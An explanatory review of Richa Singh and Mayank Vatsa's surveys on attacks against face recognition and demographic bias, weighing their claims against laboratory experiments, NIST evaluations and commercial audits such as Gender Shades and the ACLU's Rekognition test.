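# Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa's surveys of attacks and bias in face recognition

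## What the two surveys cover and how they classify the problems

Face recognition software compares images of faces to establish who a person is. People use it to unlock phones, check travellers against their passports, and search for suspects. Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa, computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, wrote two short surveys with their students on how such systems fail. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020; the 2020 survey) covers deliberate attacks and unequal performance across groups of people. *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022; the 2022 survey) leaves out attacks but also covers bias in software that guesses traits such as gender or age from a face.

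Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa wrote the first paper with Akshay Agarwal, Maneet Singh and Shruti Nagpal, when all five were at IIIT-Delhi. They wrote the second with Puspita Majumdar and Surbhi Mittal. Both papers appeared in the proceedings of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in a track for summary talks by senior researchers.

### How a system decides, and how it errs

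A neural network turns each photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes identity. The software compares two vectors and produces a similarity score, and a score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the network holds no record of particular people. It usually processes faces that were not in its training data.

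Verification compares two images and asks whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. Identification searches one image against a gallery of many people. In both, the system can declare a match between two different people or miss a match between two images of one person. For verification at threshold *t*:

- false match rate = share of different-person pairs that score at or above *t*
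- false non-match rate = share of same-person pairs that score below *t*

The true match rate is 1 minus the false non-match rate, as in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Older papers, including the 2020 survey, call the false match rate the "false accept rate." According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the current international standard uses "false accept rate" only for whole transactions, which may include several attempts.

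Suppose testers run one system at one threshold on two groups, A and B, with 10,000 different-person pairs in each, and find 10 false matches in group A and 100 in group B. The false match rates are 0.1% and 1%, so an impostor in group B who tries to pass as another member of the group is ten times as likely to succeed. Identification makes the problem worse. If a search amounts to *N* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)^*N*. For someone who is absent from a gallery of 100 people of their own group, that chance is about 9.5% in group A and 63% in group B. Some search algorithms do not make a series of separate comparisons, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's page of results by group, calls for testing those algorithms separately.

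The operator can give each group its own threshold, leaving A's alone and raising B's until only 10 of B's 10,000 pairs match. The false match rates are then equal, but more of B's legitimate users fail to match their own photographs. How many more depends on how well the system's scores separate same-person from different-person pairs in that group. If the operator raised a common threshold instead, more legitimate users in both groups would fail to match, and A's false match rate would fall below the target unnecessarily. Separate thresholds therefore equalize the false match rates but may widen the gap in how often each group's legitimate users are rejected. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) sets a stricter condition, that a verification system is fair only if all groups share both error rates at a given threshold.

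Real data behave much like the example. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition*, assembled 20,000 photographs of 800 people, split equally among eight subgroups by ethnicity and gender. A single threshold missed the intended false match rate by a factor of up to about two in some subgroups, and using a separate threshold for each subgroup brought the deviation close to zero. However, the system must then know a person's group at the moment of use, a limit that *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) also notes. Grother and colleagues would also expect a black market in stolen passports if those from some countries brought a lower threshold.

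Many academic papers report each group's errors at a fixed false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Nearly all working systems use one fixed threshold, and Grother and colleagues objected that this way of reporting hides the differences in false matches that users would encounter.

### The 2020 survey: attacks and bias as failures of robustness

Singh and Vatsa's group defined robustness as an algorithm's ability to handle intentional and unintentional variation in its input. An adversary introduces intentional variation to fool the system. Unintentional variation has other causes, such as a scarf that covers part of a face, surgery that changes a face while treating a disease, or differences in ethnicity and gender. The group sorted the problems into physical attacks, digital attacks and bias.

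Physical attacks change what the camera sees. In a presentation attack, someone holds up a printed photo or a replayed video, or wears a mask, to impersonate another person or hide their own identity. Disguise and make-up include hats, sunglasses, scarves and cosmetics. Plastic surgery permanently alters the nose, eyes, lips, ears or bone structure, so photographs taken before and after look less alike.

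Digital attacks change the image after capture and before it reaches the recognition algorithm. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, chosen to make the model err. It may be made for a single image or work across many. The group put visible alterations under a second heading, which includes morphs, retouching, tampering, synthetic faces and deepfakes. A morph blends two people's faces so that both may match the result. Retouching is common in the beauty industry, and tampering includes changes such as replacing the eye region with someone else's.

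The remaining branch is bias, in the dictionary sense of an inclination or prejudice for or against a person or group that people consider unfair. That definition suits human conduct better than software. NIST prefers the term "demographic differential", which means that an error rate is larger in one group than in another.

The scheme is easy to remember, but its categories overlap. The group's own examples of unintentional variation include surgery to treat a disease and a scarf worn in winter, yet the survey places plastic surgery and scarves under physical attacks. A deliberate disguise also meets the survey's definition of a presentation attack, which lists hiding one's identity as one of two aims. Adding up the results under "attacks" therefore wouldn't show how often adversaries defeat face recognition, because some of those results measure ordinary changes in appearance.

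The group links attacks and bias in two sentences of the 2020 survey's closing discussion. They claim that deep networks perform well on images like those in their training data but generalise poorly to unfamiliar variation, and that this weakness can both be exploited by an adversary and cause biased decisions when there is no adversary. A drawing in the introduction illustrates the claim by showing three people as three regions, with vulnerable points in the gaps between them. The group asserts this link but reports no experiment that measures both kinds of failure in the same models, and gives no argument that a model more resistant to attack would also treat groups more evenly.

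Parts of it are plausible. Presentation attack detectors often work on the kinds of attack in their training data but fail on others, and the group's own experiments found that networks are less accurate on races and ages they did not train on. NIST's tests provide some outside support. Algorithms from elsewhere have higher false match rates on East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms from Chinese developers do not. This suggests that training data matters, though Grother and colleagues did not set out to establish causes.

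Other failures fit the claim badly. A printed photo of a phone's owner can pass because the matcher recognises the face on paper and the phone doesn't check that a live person is present. A morph passes because the matcher tolerates differences between two images, as it must to recognise people as they age. If anything, these are cases of generalising too far. Identical twins produced false matches at every practical threshold in NIST's tests because they look alike. NIST also notes that photographs that under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin raise false non-matches. The drawing also misrepresents verification, where the system only compares a score with a threshold and has no region for each person. Poor generalisation probably explains some attacks and some bias, but the survey gives no grounds for treating it as the common cause.

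### The 2022 survey: where bias enters

The 2022 survey replaces the single cause with four places where bias can enter: the dataset, pre-processing, feature extraction and training, and prediction.

A dataset may hold far more faces from one group than from another. CASIA-Web, a common training set, was about 85% White and 2% Indian, according to figures cited by Robinson and colleagues. Pre-processing prepares an image for the network, for example by finding and aligning the face. If the software fails to find a face, that face never reaches the matcher. In feature extraction and training, the network may learn details that distinguish people better in one group than in another. At prediction, the system turns a score into a decision, and the common threshold in the example above causes harm at this stage.

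This scheme is more practical than the earlier one because it links each remedy to the stage where it acts. Separate thresholds, for example, act only at prediction and don't change the network's features. The scheme has no separate stage for the camera at the moment of use, which comes first in Grother and colleagues' list. This is a real gap because exposure affects false non-matches.

The group sorted bias mitigation methods by task, mainly separating face recognition from attribute prediction. This distinction matters because people have often confused the two. Grother and colleagues complained that much of the debate over bias in face recognition cited two studies of gender classification, neither of which had tested a recognition algorithm. A gender classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers based on one image, while a recognition system compares two images of people who may not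 appear in its training data, and a method that reduces bias in one may not reduce it in the other.

### What the authors ask for

The 2020 survey ends by calling for a method to compute an algorithm's robustness level, stronger defences, and new databases and test protocols to find where algorithms fail. The group wanted the robustness level, the most ambitious of these, to show whether an algorithm would behave in a biased way. A single figure could do that only if bias and vulnerability to attack were correlated. The survey proposes no scale for the robustness level and no set of attacks to test against.

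Such figures now exist for bias alone. According to NIST, a 2024 international standard requires two of them. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For groups A and B above, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 1% is about 0.32%, so the measure is about 3.2. Equal error rates would give 1. Neither figure measures the effect of masks or perturbations.

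Singh, Vatsa and Nalini Ratha, a biometrics researcher at the University at Buffalo, set out a wider agenda in *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a tutorial they wrote in 2020 and presented at a data science conference in January 2021. It lists six issues for AI systems in general: bias and fairness, explainability, defence against adversarial attacks, privacy and security in model building, "being decent", and model attribution, which means disclosing where data and models came from and giving credit for them.

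Decency, the odd one out, concerns the manners of chatbots and similar agents, some of which their makers had withdrawn after indecent replies. The three proposed a "Decent AI Turing Test", in which a human evaluator asks a question without knowing whether a decent person or a machine will answer, then judges whether the reply is correct and decent. The machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell it from the decent person. Neither decency nor this test has an obvious use for a face matcher, whose output is a number.

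The tutorial still asks for defences, but only against adversarial attacks, not masks or disguises. The earlier request for a robustness level becomes an open question about how to measure trustworthiness automatically. Bias and attacks are now separate issues, each with its own literature. The tutorial calls for research on the links among all six issues, but it does not repeat the earlier claim that bias and attacks share a cause.

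### How the surveys chose their literature

Neither survey lists the databases searched, the search terms, the cutoff date, or the reasons for excluding papers. This is a fair criticism of the 2022 survey, because its abstract promises a "systematic review", and readers ordinarily expect to be able to repeat the search behind one. The format explains some of the omission. In the call for the 2020 track, AAAI (2019) asked for papers of two to six pages on a body of research and noted that summary talks generally also include results from researchers other than the speaker, so the speaker's own work was the expected starting point.

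The 2020 survey fits that description. Singh or Vatsa co-authored 27 of the 65 works in its reference list. The share is highest where the group helped found the subject. Five of the eight works cited on plastic surgery are the group's own, including the dataset that most of that research depends on. The section on bias cites seven works, only one of them by the group, but five of the other six deal with attribute prediction or face detection. The only evidence the section cites on bias in recognition itself is a news report about Amazon's Rekognition software and the group's own preprint. It does not cite NIST's large study, which came out in December 2019, about four weeks after AAAI's deadline for final copy.

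## Laboratory attacks and the defences tested against them

### Crude damage to digital images

Much research on adversarial perturbations assumes an attacker who can study a network and compute which pixels to change. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, including Singh and Vatsa, asked whether an attacker needs to do this. They damaged photographs in five crude ways: thin black lines across the image, random noise, and black patches over the brow, the eyes or the beard area.

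They ran four deep networks and one commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. The photographs came from two public databases, MEDS (858 images of 518 people) and PaSC (4,688 images of 293 people). For each kind of damage they altered a random half of the images, compared the images again, and measured the true match rate at a 1% false match rate. The results for black lines, in percent, with losses in percentage points, were:

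| System | MEDS, clean | MEDS, lines | Loss | PaSC, clean | PaSC, lines | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 24.1 | 20.9 | 3.2 | 40.3 | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 17.2 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 29.3 |
| VGG-Face | 78.4 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 54.3 | 3.2 | 51.1 |
| LightCNN | 89.3 | 80.1 | 9.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 35.5 |
| L-CSSE | 89.1 | 81.9 | 7.2 | 61.2 | 43.1 | 18.1 |

Goswami and colleagues concluded that deep networks lose more performance than the older kind of matcher. That holds for the black lines on both databases when losses are measured in percentage points. Their discussion understated the difference because it compared VGG-Face's 28.1-point loss on MEDS with the other systems' losses on PaSC, where VGG-Face lost 51.1 points.

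But the commercial matcher's match rate on MEDS was already low. It lost 13% of the matches it had made on clean images, against 10% for LightCNN and 8% for L-CSSE, and every deep network did more than twice as well on the damaged images as the commercial matcher did on clean ones. A black band over the eyes reversed the ranking. The commercial matcher's true match rate fell to zero on both databases, while the deep networks kept rates between 6.5% and 39.1%. The experiment shows that all five systems are fragile, but it is weak evidence that deep learning is the reason.

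The PaSC figures also suggest that damaging the images made false matches more likely, in addition to causing missed matches. If a random half of the images are damaged, about a quarter of all pairs still consist of two clean images, whose scores do not change. At the old threshold, those pairs alone would have kept VGG-Face's true match rate near 13.6%, a quarter of 54.3%. The reported rate is 3.2%, so the threshold needed for a 1% false match rate must have risen, presumably because damaged photographs of different people received high similarity scores. A working system with a fixed threshold would therefore match some strangers to each other, which is a worse security failure than turning away a legitimate user.

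The team also tried two kinds of computed perturbation on VGG-Face, one tailored to each image and one that applies the same noise to every image. On PaSC these did about as much harm as the crude damage, but on MEDS they had minimal effect, which the team attributed to its higher-quality photographs. Other researchers had more success with computed attacks. Singh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dabouei and others in which small shifts of facial landmarks fooled leading networks more than 98% of the time.

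Experiments like these can prove that a particular network has a weakness, but they cannot measure how often attacks would succeed against a phone or a passport gate. There, an attacker must first get an altered image into the system and then past any checks that run before the matcher. In the 2018 study, only about 60% of the damaged faces passed a standard face detector, so a system with that detector would have discarded the rest before matching.

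### A defence that looks inside the network

Goswami and colleagues' defence assumes that a damaged image disturbs a network's inner layers as well as its final output. The defence has two parts, detection and repair.

To detect damaged images, they first passed 40,000 clean photographs from a third database, Multi-PIE, through the network and recorded each layer's average response. They then measured how far a new image's response in each layer lay from that average. For each number in the layer, they divided the absolute difference between response and average by the sum of their absolute values, then added up the results. VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each image yields 20 distances. They trained a standard classifier on the distances from 10,000 clean and 10,000 damaged images to tell the two apart.

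For repair, they compared how each filter, a small pattern detector within a layer, responded to a damaged image and to the clean original. They switched off a share of the worst-affected filters in the layers that the damage disturbed most. They also smoothed the image before the network processed it. The system applies both measures only to images that the detector flags.

Detection was 99.7% to 99.9% accurate on PaSC with VGG-Face, but only 84% to 87% accurate on MEDS. The lowest accuracy was 68.4%, for LightCNN and black lines on MEDS, where guessing would score 50%. Very bright or dark photographs caused false alarms. Using just one of the 20 distances gave 95.8% accuracy on PaSC, which suggests that the damage was easy to detect.

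Repair recovered much less. In this test, VGG-Face's true match rate on PaSC fell from 54.3% on clean images to 14.6% on distorted ones, and repair raised it to 24.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. On MEDS the same network regained about a fifth of its loss. LightCNN regained 30% of its loss on PaSC and 41% on MEDS. The team reported no result for smoothing alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching off filters. The training images also had the same five kinds of damage as the test images.

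A more serious objection is that none of the attacks in these experiments was designed to evade the detector; the computed perturbations targeted only VGG-Face. An attacker who knows about a detector can look for changes that mislead the matcher without being detected, so a defence tested only against attackers unaware of it may offer little protection. In their 2020 survey, Singh and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper on circumventing defences and a 2019 paper by Carlini and others on how to evaluate robustness. Yet they describe their own group's defences, including a longer 2019 version of this one, without asking whether any would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

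The defence may still be useful for catching spoiled images, even if it fails as security. Goswami and colleagues modelled their crude image damage on distortions that occur in ordinary use, and a faulty camera or a bad scan does not adapt to the detector. This argument doesn't cover the computed perturbations, which only an adversary would produce.

The survey also praises one of the group's designs, which borrows from blockchain and uses cryptographic keys to reveal tampering with the network's layers. This protects the network but would not help against an altered photograph.

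### Masks and live tests

The group began its work on physical attacks with very little data. In 2017 Manjani and others, including Singh and Vatsa, assembled what the 2020 survey calls the first database of silicone-mask attacks. It contained 130 YouTube videos of real faces and of people in masks. Their detector's error rate was 6% lower than that of the best earlier method on familiar data and at least 17% lower on unfamiliar data. The survey doesn't give the error rates, so it is unclear how many masks the detector missed. The group also found that an attacker can fool a presentation attack detector, not just a matcher.

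Silicone masks now look like one of the easier cases. In NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, the best algorithm for detecting impersonation missed none of the 207 still images of silicone masks, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4% if the images count as independent trials. Four algorithms also missed none of the printed photos and replayed screens, but error rates rose for every algorithm when the picture was zoomed in to hide the edges of the paper or tablet.

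Other attacks were much more successful. NIST withheld the names of the types that few or no developers could handle. For one of them, the best algorithm missed 13% of attempts at impersonation and 62% of attempts to avoid recognition. Yet all the attack types were already public, so developers could have prepared for them. Adding the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single one against every type of impersonation, which suggests that different products catch different attacks.

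NIST ran this test on stored images, without special sensors or checks that ask the user to blink or turn their head. The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested complete products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). The trade news site Biometric Update reports in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* that the 2026 results covered 12 passive systems, which need no action from the user, and six active ones. Only one passive system, from Paravision, met the limit on missed attacks. It missed 1.7% and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

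The two tests used different attacks and different products, so the gap between their results does not measure how much performance drops outside the laboratory. The gap is still a good reason not to treat the best score in NIST's tables as typical of the products a bank or government office would buy.

### Disguises and look-alikes

A disguise competition tests the matcher itself, without a separate attack detector. For *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2018) gathered 11,157 images of 1,000 people, mostly celebrities whose pictures they found online. The set includes 4,814 images of the subjects in disguise and 4,440 of "impersonators", a label that also covers people who happen to look like the subject. Twelve teams entered the competition.

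In one test, systems had to match people in disguise to their other photographs. The best entry matched 90.65% of same-person pairs at a 1% false match rate and 80.56% at 0.1%. In another, systems had to tell impersonators from the real subject, whose two photographs showed no disguise. The best entry scored 96.80% at 1% but only 57.64% at 0.1%, so impersonators were harder to handle than disguises only at the stricter rate. At that rate, the system would let in one impersonator pair in a thousand but turn away more than 40% of undisguised, legitimate users.

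At the stricter setting, at least two of the three best systems failed to match 3,298 of the 13,897 same-person pairs in the test set. In most of the pairs that the systems missed, something covered the area around the eyes. Covered eyes had also caused errors in the experiments with black patches.

A second competition, in 2019, added plastic surgery and bridal make-up. Singh and colleagues report that the leading entries did well at looser thresholds but found under 10% of true matches when no false matches were allowed, and that impersonators were again the hardest group. The 10% figure is hard to interpret because the single most similar pair of different people sets the threshold, so one extraordinary likeness or one mislabelled photograph can give an otherwise good system a low score. The result for surgery is easier to interpret. Standard deep networks matched about half of the same-person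 pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. The group had started this line of work ten years earlier, and its database of 900 people before and after surgery was still the only public one in 2020.

Look-alikes remain a problem for current products. In the part of the Homeland Security rally that compared selfies with identity documents, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system falsely matched impostors who shared the victim's demographic traits about 11 times as often as random impostors. Only Paravision's system kept the false match rate for these demographically similar impostors below 0.01%. Impostors chosen for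 a personal likeness to the victim would presumably be falsely matched even more often.

### Morphs and retouched photographs

Morphs matter most in passports, because two people can travel on one genuine document if an office prints a morph in it. Singh and colleagues credit Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni with first showing, in 2014, that commercial matchers accept morphs. Singh's group then made videos of 129 people with Snapchat's face-swapping feature and found that a commercial matcher and the iPhone's built-in face unlocking were both vulnerable to them.

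In a 2019 study, the group blended faces or replaced single regions with someone else's, which reduced the accuracy of OpenFace and VGG-Face by at least 30%. Blending faces and replacing the eyes reduced it most. Retouching lowered a commercial system's matching accuracy by up to 25%. These experiments mostly measure evasion, where an altered picture no longer matches its owner. Passport fraud instead depends on a picture that matches both its owner and an accomplice, so NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, measures the share of morphs that match both people, at a threshold where one pair of strangers in 10,000 would match.

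Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, an account of a 2026 talk by Mei Ngan of NIST, compares face-matching algorithms from five leading developers over seven years. The algorithms now miss far fewer ordinary matches, but morphs deceive them almost as easily as before. This is further evidence against the 2020 survey's claim that attacks succeed because networks generalise poorly.

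Ngan suggested that the morphing problem might go away if developers could make algorithms that tell twins apart. In slides from 2025, NIST showed that two leading algorithms still wrongly matched a pair of twins, and also matched Ngan with her sister. Two strangers would score that high in fewer than one in two million comparisons.

Separate morph detectors have made more progress. Ngan and Grother (2025) distinguish two designs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph for traces of blending. They work on morphs made with software they were trained on, but often do very poorly on others. Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a picture taken at the border gate, and their accuracy varies less between kinds of morph. According to Ngan's 2026 figures, a leading detector of the second design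 catches about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. Suppose an office checks 10,000 photographs a day and ten of them are morphs. The detector would catch about seven and also flag about 100 honest applicants, so staff would have to clear roughly 14 honest applicants for every morph they caught. Ngan proposed running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. It is more reliable for the passport office to take the photograph itself, because the applicant then cannot submit a morph.

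### Deepfakes in remote identity checks

When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank does not control the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or synthetic video directly into the software. Biometric Update's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report and Buyer's Guide* describes such attacks as one of the fastest-growing threats to digital identity systems, though its publisher has an interest in the threat being large. NIST's 2023 test of attack detectors did not include injection attacks.

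The 2020 survey mentions deepfakes only briefly but calls for universal detectors that can handle many kinds of attack. Researchers now have far more data for building them. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a set of 679,097 forged videos, more than 5,000 times the size of the silicone-mask database. The set covers 14 physical and 40 digital attacks on each of 2,875 people. A detector trained on these 54 kinds of attack may still miss a new kind, which is where detectors have usually failed.

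Commercial tests have the same limit. ID Tech Wire (2026) relays a claim by the vendor Aware that none of 600 injection attempts got past its product in a laboratory test using ten kinds of attack tool and four methods. If the attempts were independent, that result would put the success rate of those attacks below about 0.5%, but the rate for other tools could be higher.

Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that, in September 2026, Homeland Security was extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. The rally's earlier liveness results concern presentation attacks, so a product that did well may still accept an injected video.

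## Experiments and audits that measure bias

### Networks trained on a single race

The 2020 survey's case for bias in recognition itself rests mainly on an experiment by Singh and Vatsa's own group. Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, ran 36 tests on four neural networks. They trained one of the four, LightCNN-9, from scratch on either white or Black faces, then tested each version on people it had not seen. The true match rates at a 1% false match rate were:

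| Training faces | White test pairs | Black test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Black | 28.9% | 84.3% |

Psychologists have long observed that people recognise faces of their own race more easily, and Nagpal and colleagues concluded that networks behave similarly. However, all the white faces in their study came from one photo collection, Multi-PIE, and all the Black faces from another, MORPH, so a network tested on an unfamiliar race was also tested on an unfamiliar kind of photograph. Multi-PIE has about 130 images per person, with varied lighting and expressions, while MORPH has about five.

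To separate the effects of race and photography, the group tested both versions on Racial Faces in the Wild, a set of internet photographs that neither was trained on. On the white faces in this set, the version trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the other. This suggests that race has an effect, but the drop on Multi-PIE was 64%, so much of the original gap probably came from the photographs.

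The check is also incomplete. Multi-PIE's varied lighting may be better preparation for internet photographs. If so, the version trained on it would also do better on Black faces, but it would do worse if race were the cause. Nagpal and colleagues mention a similar trend on this test set but give a figure only for white faces.

The other three networks provide firmer evidence. They had already trained on 10 million or more images, and this time the white and Black test faces came from the same set. ResNet-50 matched 90.6% of white pairs and 77.3% of Black pairs, so it missed Black pairs 2.4 times as often. SENet-50 had a similar gap. LightCNN-29 had a larger one, matching 82.1% of white pairs and 58.2% of Black pairs. The group blamed the training data but did not vary the racial mix of those millions of images.

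Nagpal and colleagues also mapped the parts of the face that each network relied on, and compared the maps with a 1975 study of how white and Black people describe faces. For the version trained on Black faces, one kind of map highlighted the lips and the area above the eyes, while another highlighted the nose and chin. Because the maps differ, they are weak evidence that the network relies on the same facial features as people do.

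The claim of an "own-age bias" has even less support. The group trained three versions of LightCNN-9, one each on ages 0–14, 15–32 and 33 or over, but tested each only on its own age group, so the experiment can't show whether a network does better on the ages it trained on. The large networks were less accurate on children. ResNet-50, for example, matched under 45% of pairs aged 0–14, against more than 80% of those aged 15–32. This is a serious weakness, but it may arise because children's faces are harder to tell apart, whatever ages a network trains on.

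### Tests of commercial systems

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the best-known audit of commercial face software, but it tested gender classification, not face recognition. They collected official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels. Three commercial classifiers misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

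Skin type largely coincided with continent in this set. Buolamwini and Gebru classified 86% of the African members as having darker skin, against 3% of the Europeans, so differences between the parliaments' photographs could have contributed to the measured bias. South Africa allows a comparison within one country because about a fifth of its members had lighter skin.

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) searched for every member of Congress in a gallery of 25,000 arrest photos, using Amazon's Rekognition software at its default settings. The test cost $12.33. The software falsely matched 28 members, and nearly 40% of those were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

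With 535 members, that means the software falsely matched roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such tests. Nagpal and colleagues wrongly reported that the software had misclassified 40% of the members of colour, which would be about 43 people, more than the total number of false matches.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) considered the default of 80% acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but not for identifying people, and advised police to use at least 95%. The company's blog post, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), recommended 99%. Amazon reran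 the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

The reply is fair about the number of errors. The ACLU's test involved about 13 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is a rate of roughly one in 480,000. Even so, about one search in 20 returned a wrong person, and only a much stricter threshold could prevent that. But Amazon had chosen the default threshold, and its advice to police was inconsistent. The percentages are also misleading, since NIST warns that users cannot read similarity scores as probabilities.

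A stricter threshold doesn't explain why people of colour had more false matches. Amazon separately suggested that the arrest photos might contain a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would create more chances of a false match. Snow does not give the racial make-up of the arrest photos, so the test cannot distinguish this explanation from a weakness in the matcher.

NIST's 2019 study was far larger and used one fixed threshold for all groups. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. In application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East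 Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

The NIST study found two to five times as many false matches for women as for men. This result fills a gap in the 2020 survey, whose abstract mentions age and gender although its evidence on recognition concerns race and age. Neither survey cites the NIST study, although the second appeared in 2022, two years after the first.

In US mugshots, NIST found the fewest missed matches among Black faces, whereas the networks tested by Nagpal and colleagues missed more matches for Black faces. This apparent conflict may be partly due to how each team set the threshold. Nagpal and colleagues held the false match rate at 1%, which in effect gives each race its own threshold. A network that makes more false matches among Black people then needs a stricter threshold for them, which can cause more missed matches.

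Photo quality also matters. In NIST's lower-quality border photographs, people from Africa and the Caribbean had more missed matches. Grother and colleagues did not test internet photographs or surveillance video, which are often of worse quality.

### What happens when photographs get worse

In 2021 Singh and Vatsa's group tested the effect of image quality directly. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, took four pre-trained networks and degraded one photograph in each pair. Unlike the group's 2018 experiment on damaged images, this one compared the effect across gender and skin colour. The results for LightCNN-29 under increasing blur, at a 1% false match rate, were:

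| Blur strength | Men matched | Women matched | Gap in points | Women's misses as a multiple of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00% | 99.83% | 0.17 | – |
| 2.0 | 99.83% | 99.40% | 0.43 | 3.5 |
| 2.4 | 99.73% | 98.43% | 1.30 | 5.8 |
| 3.0 | 98.83% | 96.40% | 2.43 | 3.1 |
| 3.4 | 96.87% | 91.37% | 5.50 | 2.8 |
| 4.0 | 84.70% | 72.27% | 12.43 | 1.8 |

Majumdar and colleagues concluded that blur makes an unbiased model biased. Their measure of bias, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, rises with the gap in percentage points. In the last two columns, which were calculated from their figures, that gap grew almost tenfold as blur increased from 2.4 to 4.0, while women's relative disadvantage shrank.

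The network may also have been more biased at the start than it appeared, because a test can reveal little difference between groups when the network matches nearly every pair. Either way, equal results on clear portraits do not guarantee equal results on poor-quality ones.

The type of image distortion determines which group is affected more. Extra brightness hurt recognition of light-skinned faces more. At twice the original brightness, the network ArcFace matched 43.8% of light-skinned pairs and 85.5% of dark-skinned pairs. Covering the nose hurt recognition of dark-skinned faces more in three of the four networks. The research group reported that Gaussian noise, a kind of random noise, affected men and women about equally. This roughly holds for ResNet-50 at the strongest noise setting, where the gap between men and women was 6.3 points, compared with 5.0 on clean images. At the next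 strongest setting, however, the gap was 10.8 points.

This study is the closest the group came to testing the 2020 survey's link between robustness and bias. It shows that a single change to an image can cause errors and make them more common for some groups than others. It is much less clear whether more robust networks are also fairer. LightCNN-29 performed best under heavy blur and had the smallest gap between men and women, which is consistent with the idea. But ResNet-50 had almost no racial gap at double brightness because it matched under 4% of pairs from either group. Four networks are too few to answer the question, and none of the distortions were adversarial attacks.

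### The evidence by 2026

Commercial algorithms have become much more accurate, but large relative differences between demographic groups remain. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on NIST's current tables, last updated in March 2025, which compare pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The most accurate system's false match rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000).

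That is the most extreme comparison, and dividing one small, uncertain rate by another magnifies the uncertainty. Averages over several systems are steadier. Across the ten most accurate systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

Mislabelled photographs could account for some of this, since two pictures of one person under different names would be counted as a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5 in practice. The company has an interest in a low figure, and the report includes no data to support it.

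Some face recognition algorithms show much smaller differences between demographic groups than others. In December 2025 NIST published slides comparing two algorithms on one-to-many searches. With one, false alarms were about 200 times more common for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times more common for West African women. With the other, no group's false alarm rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

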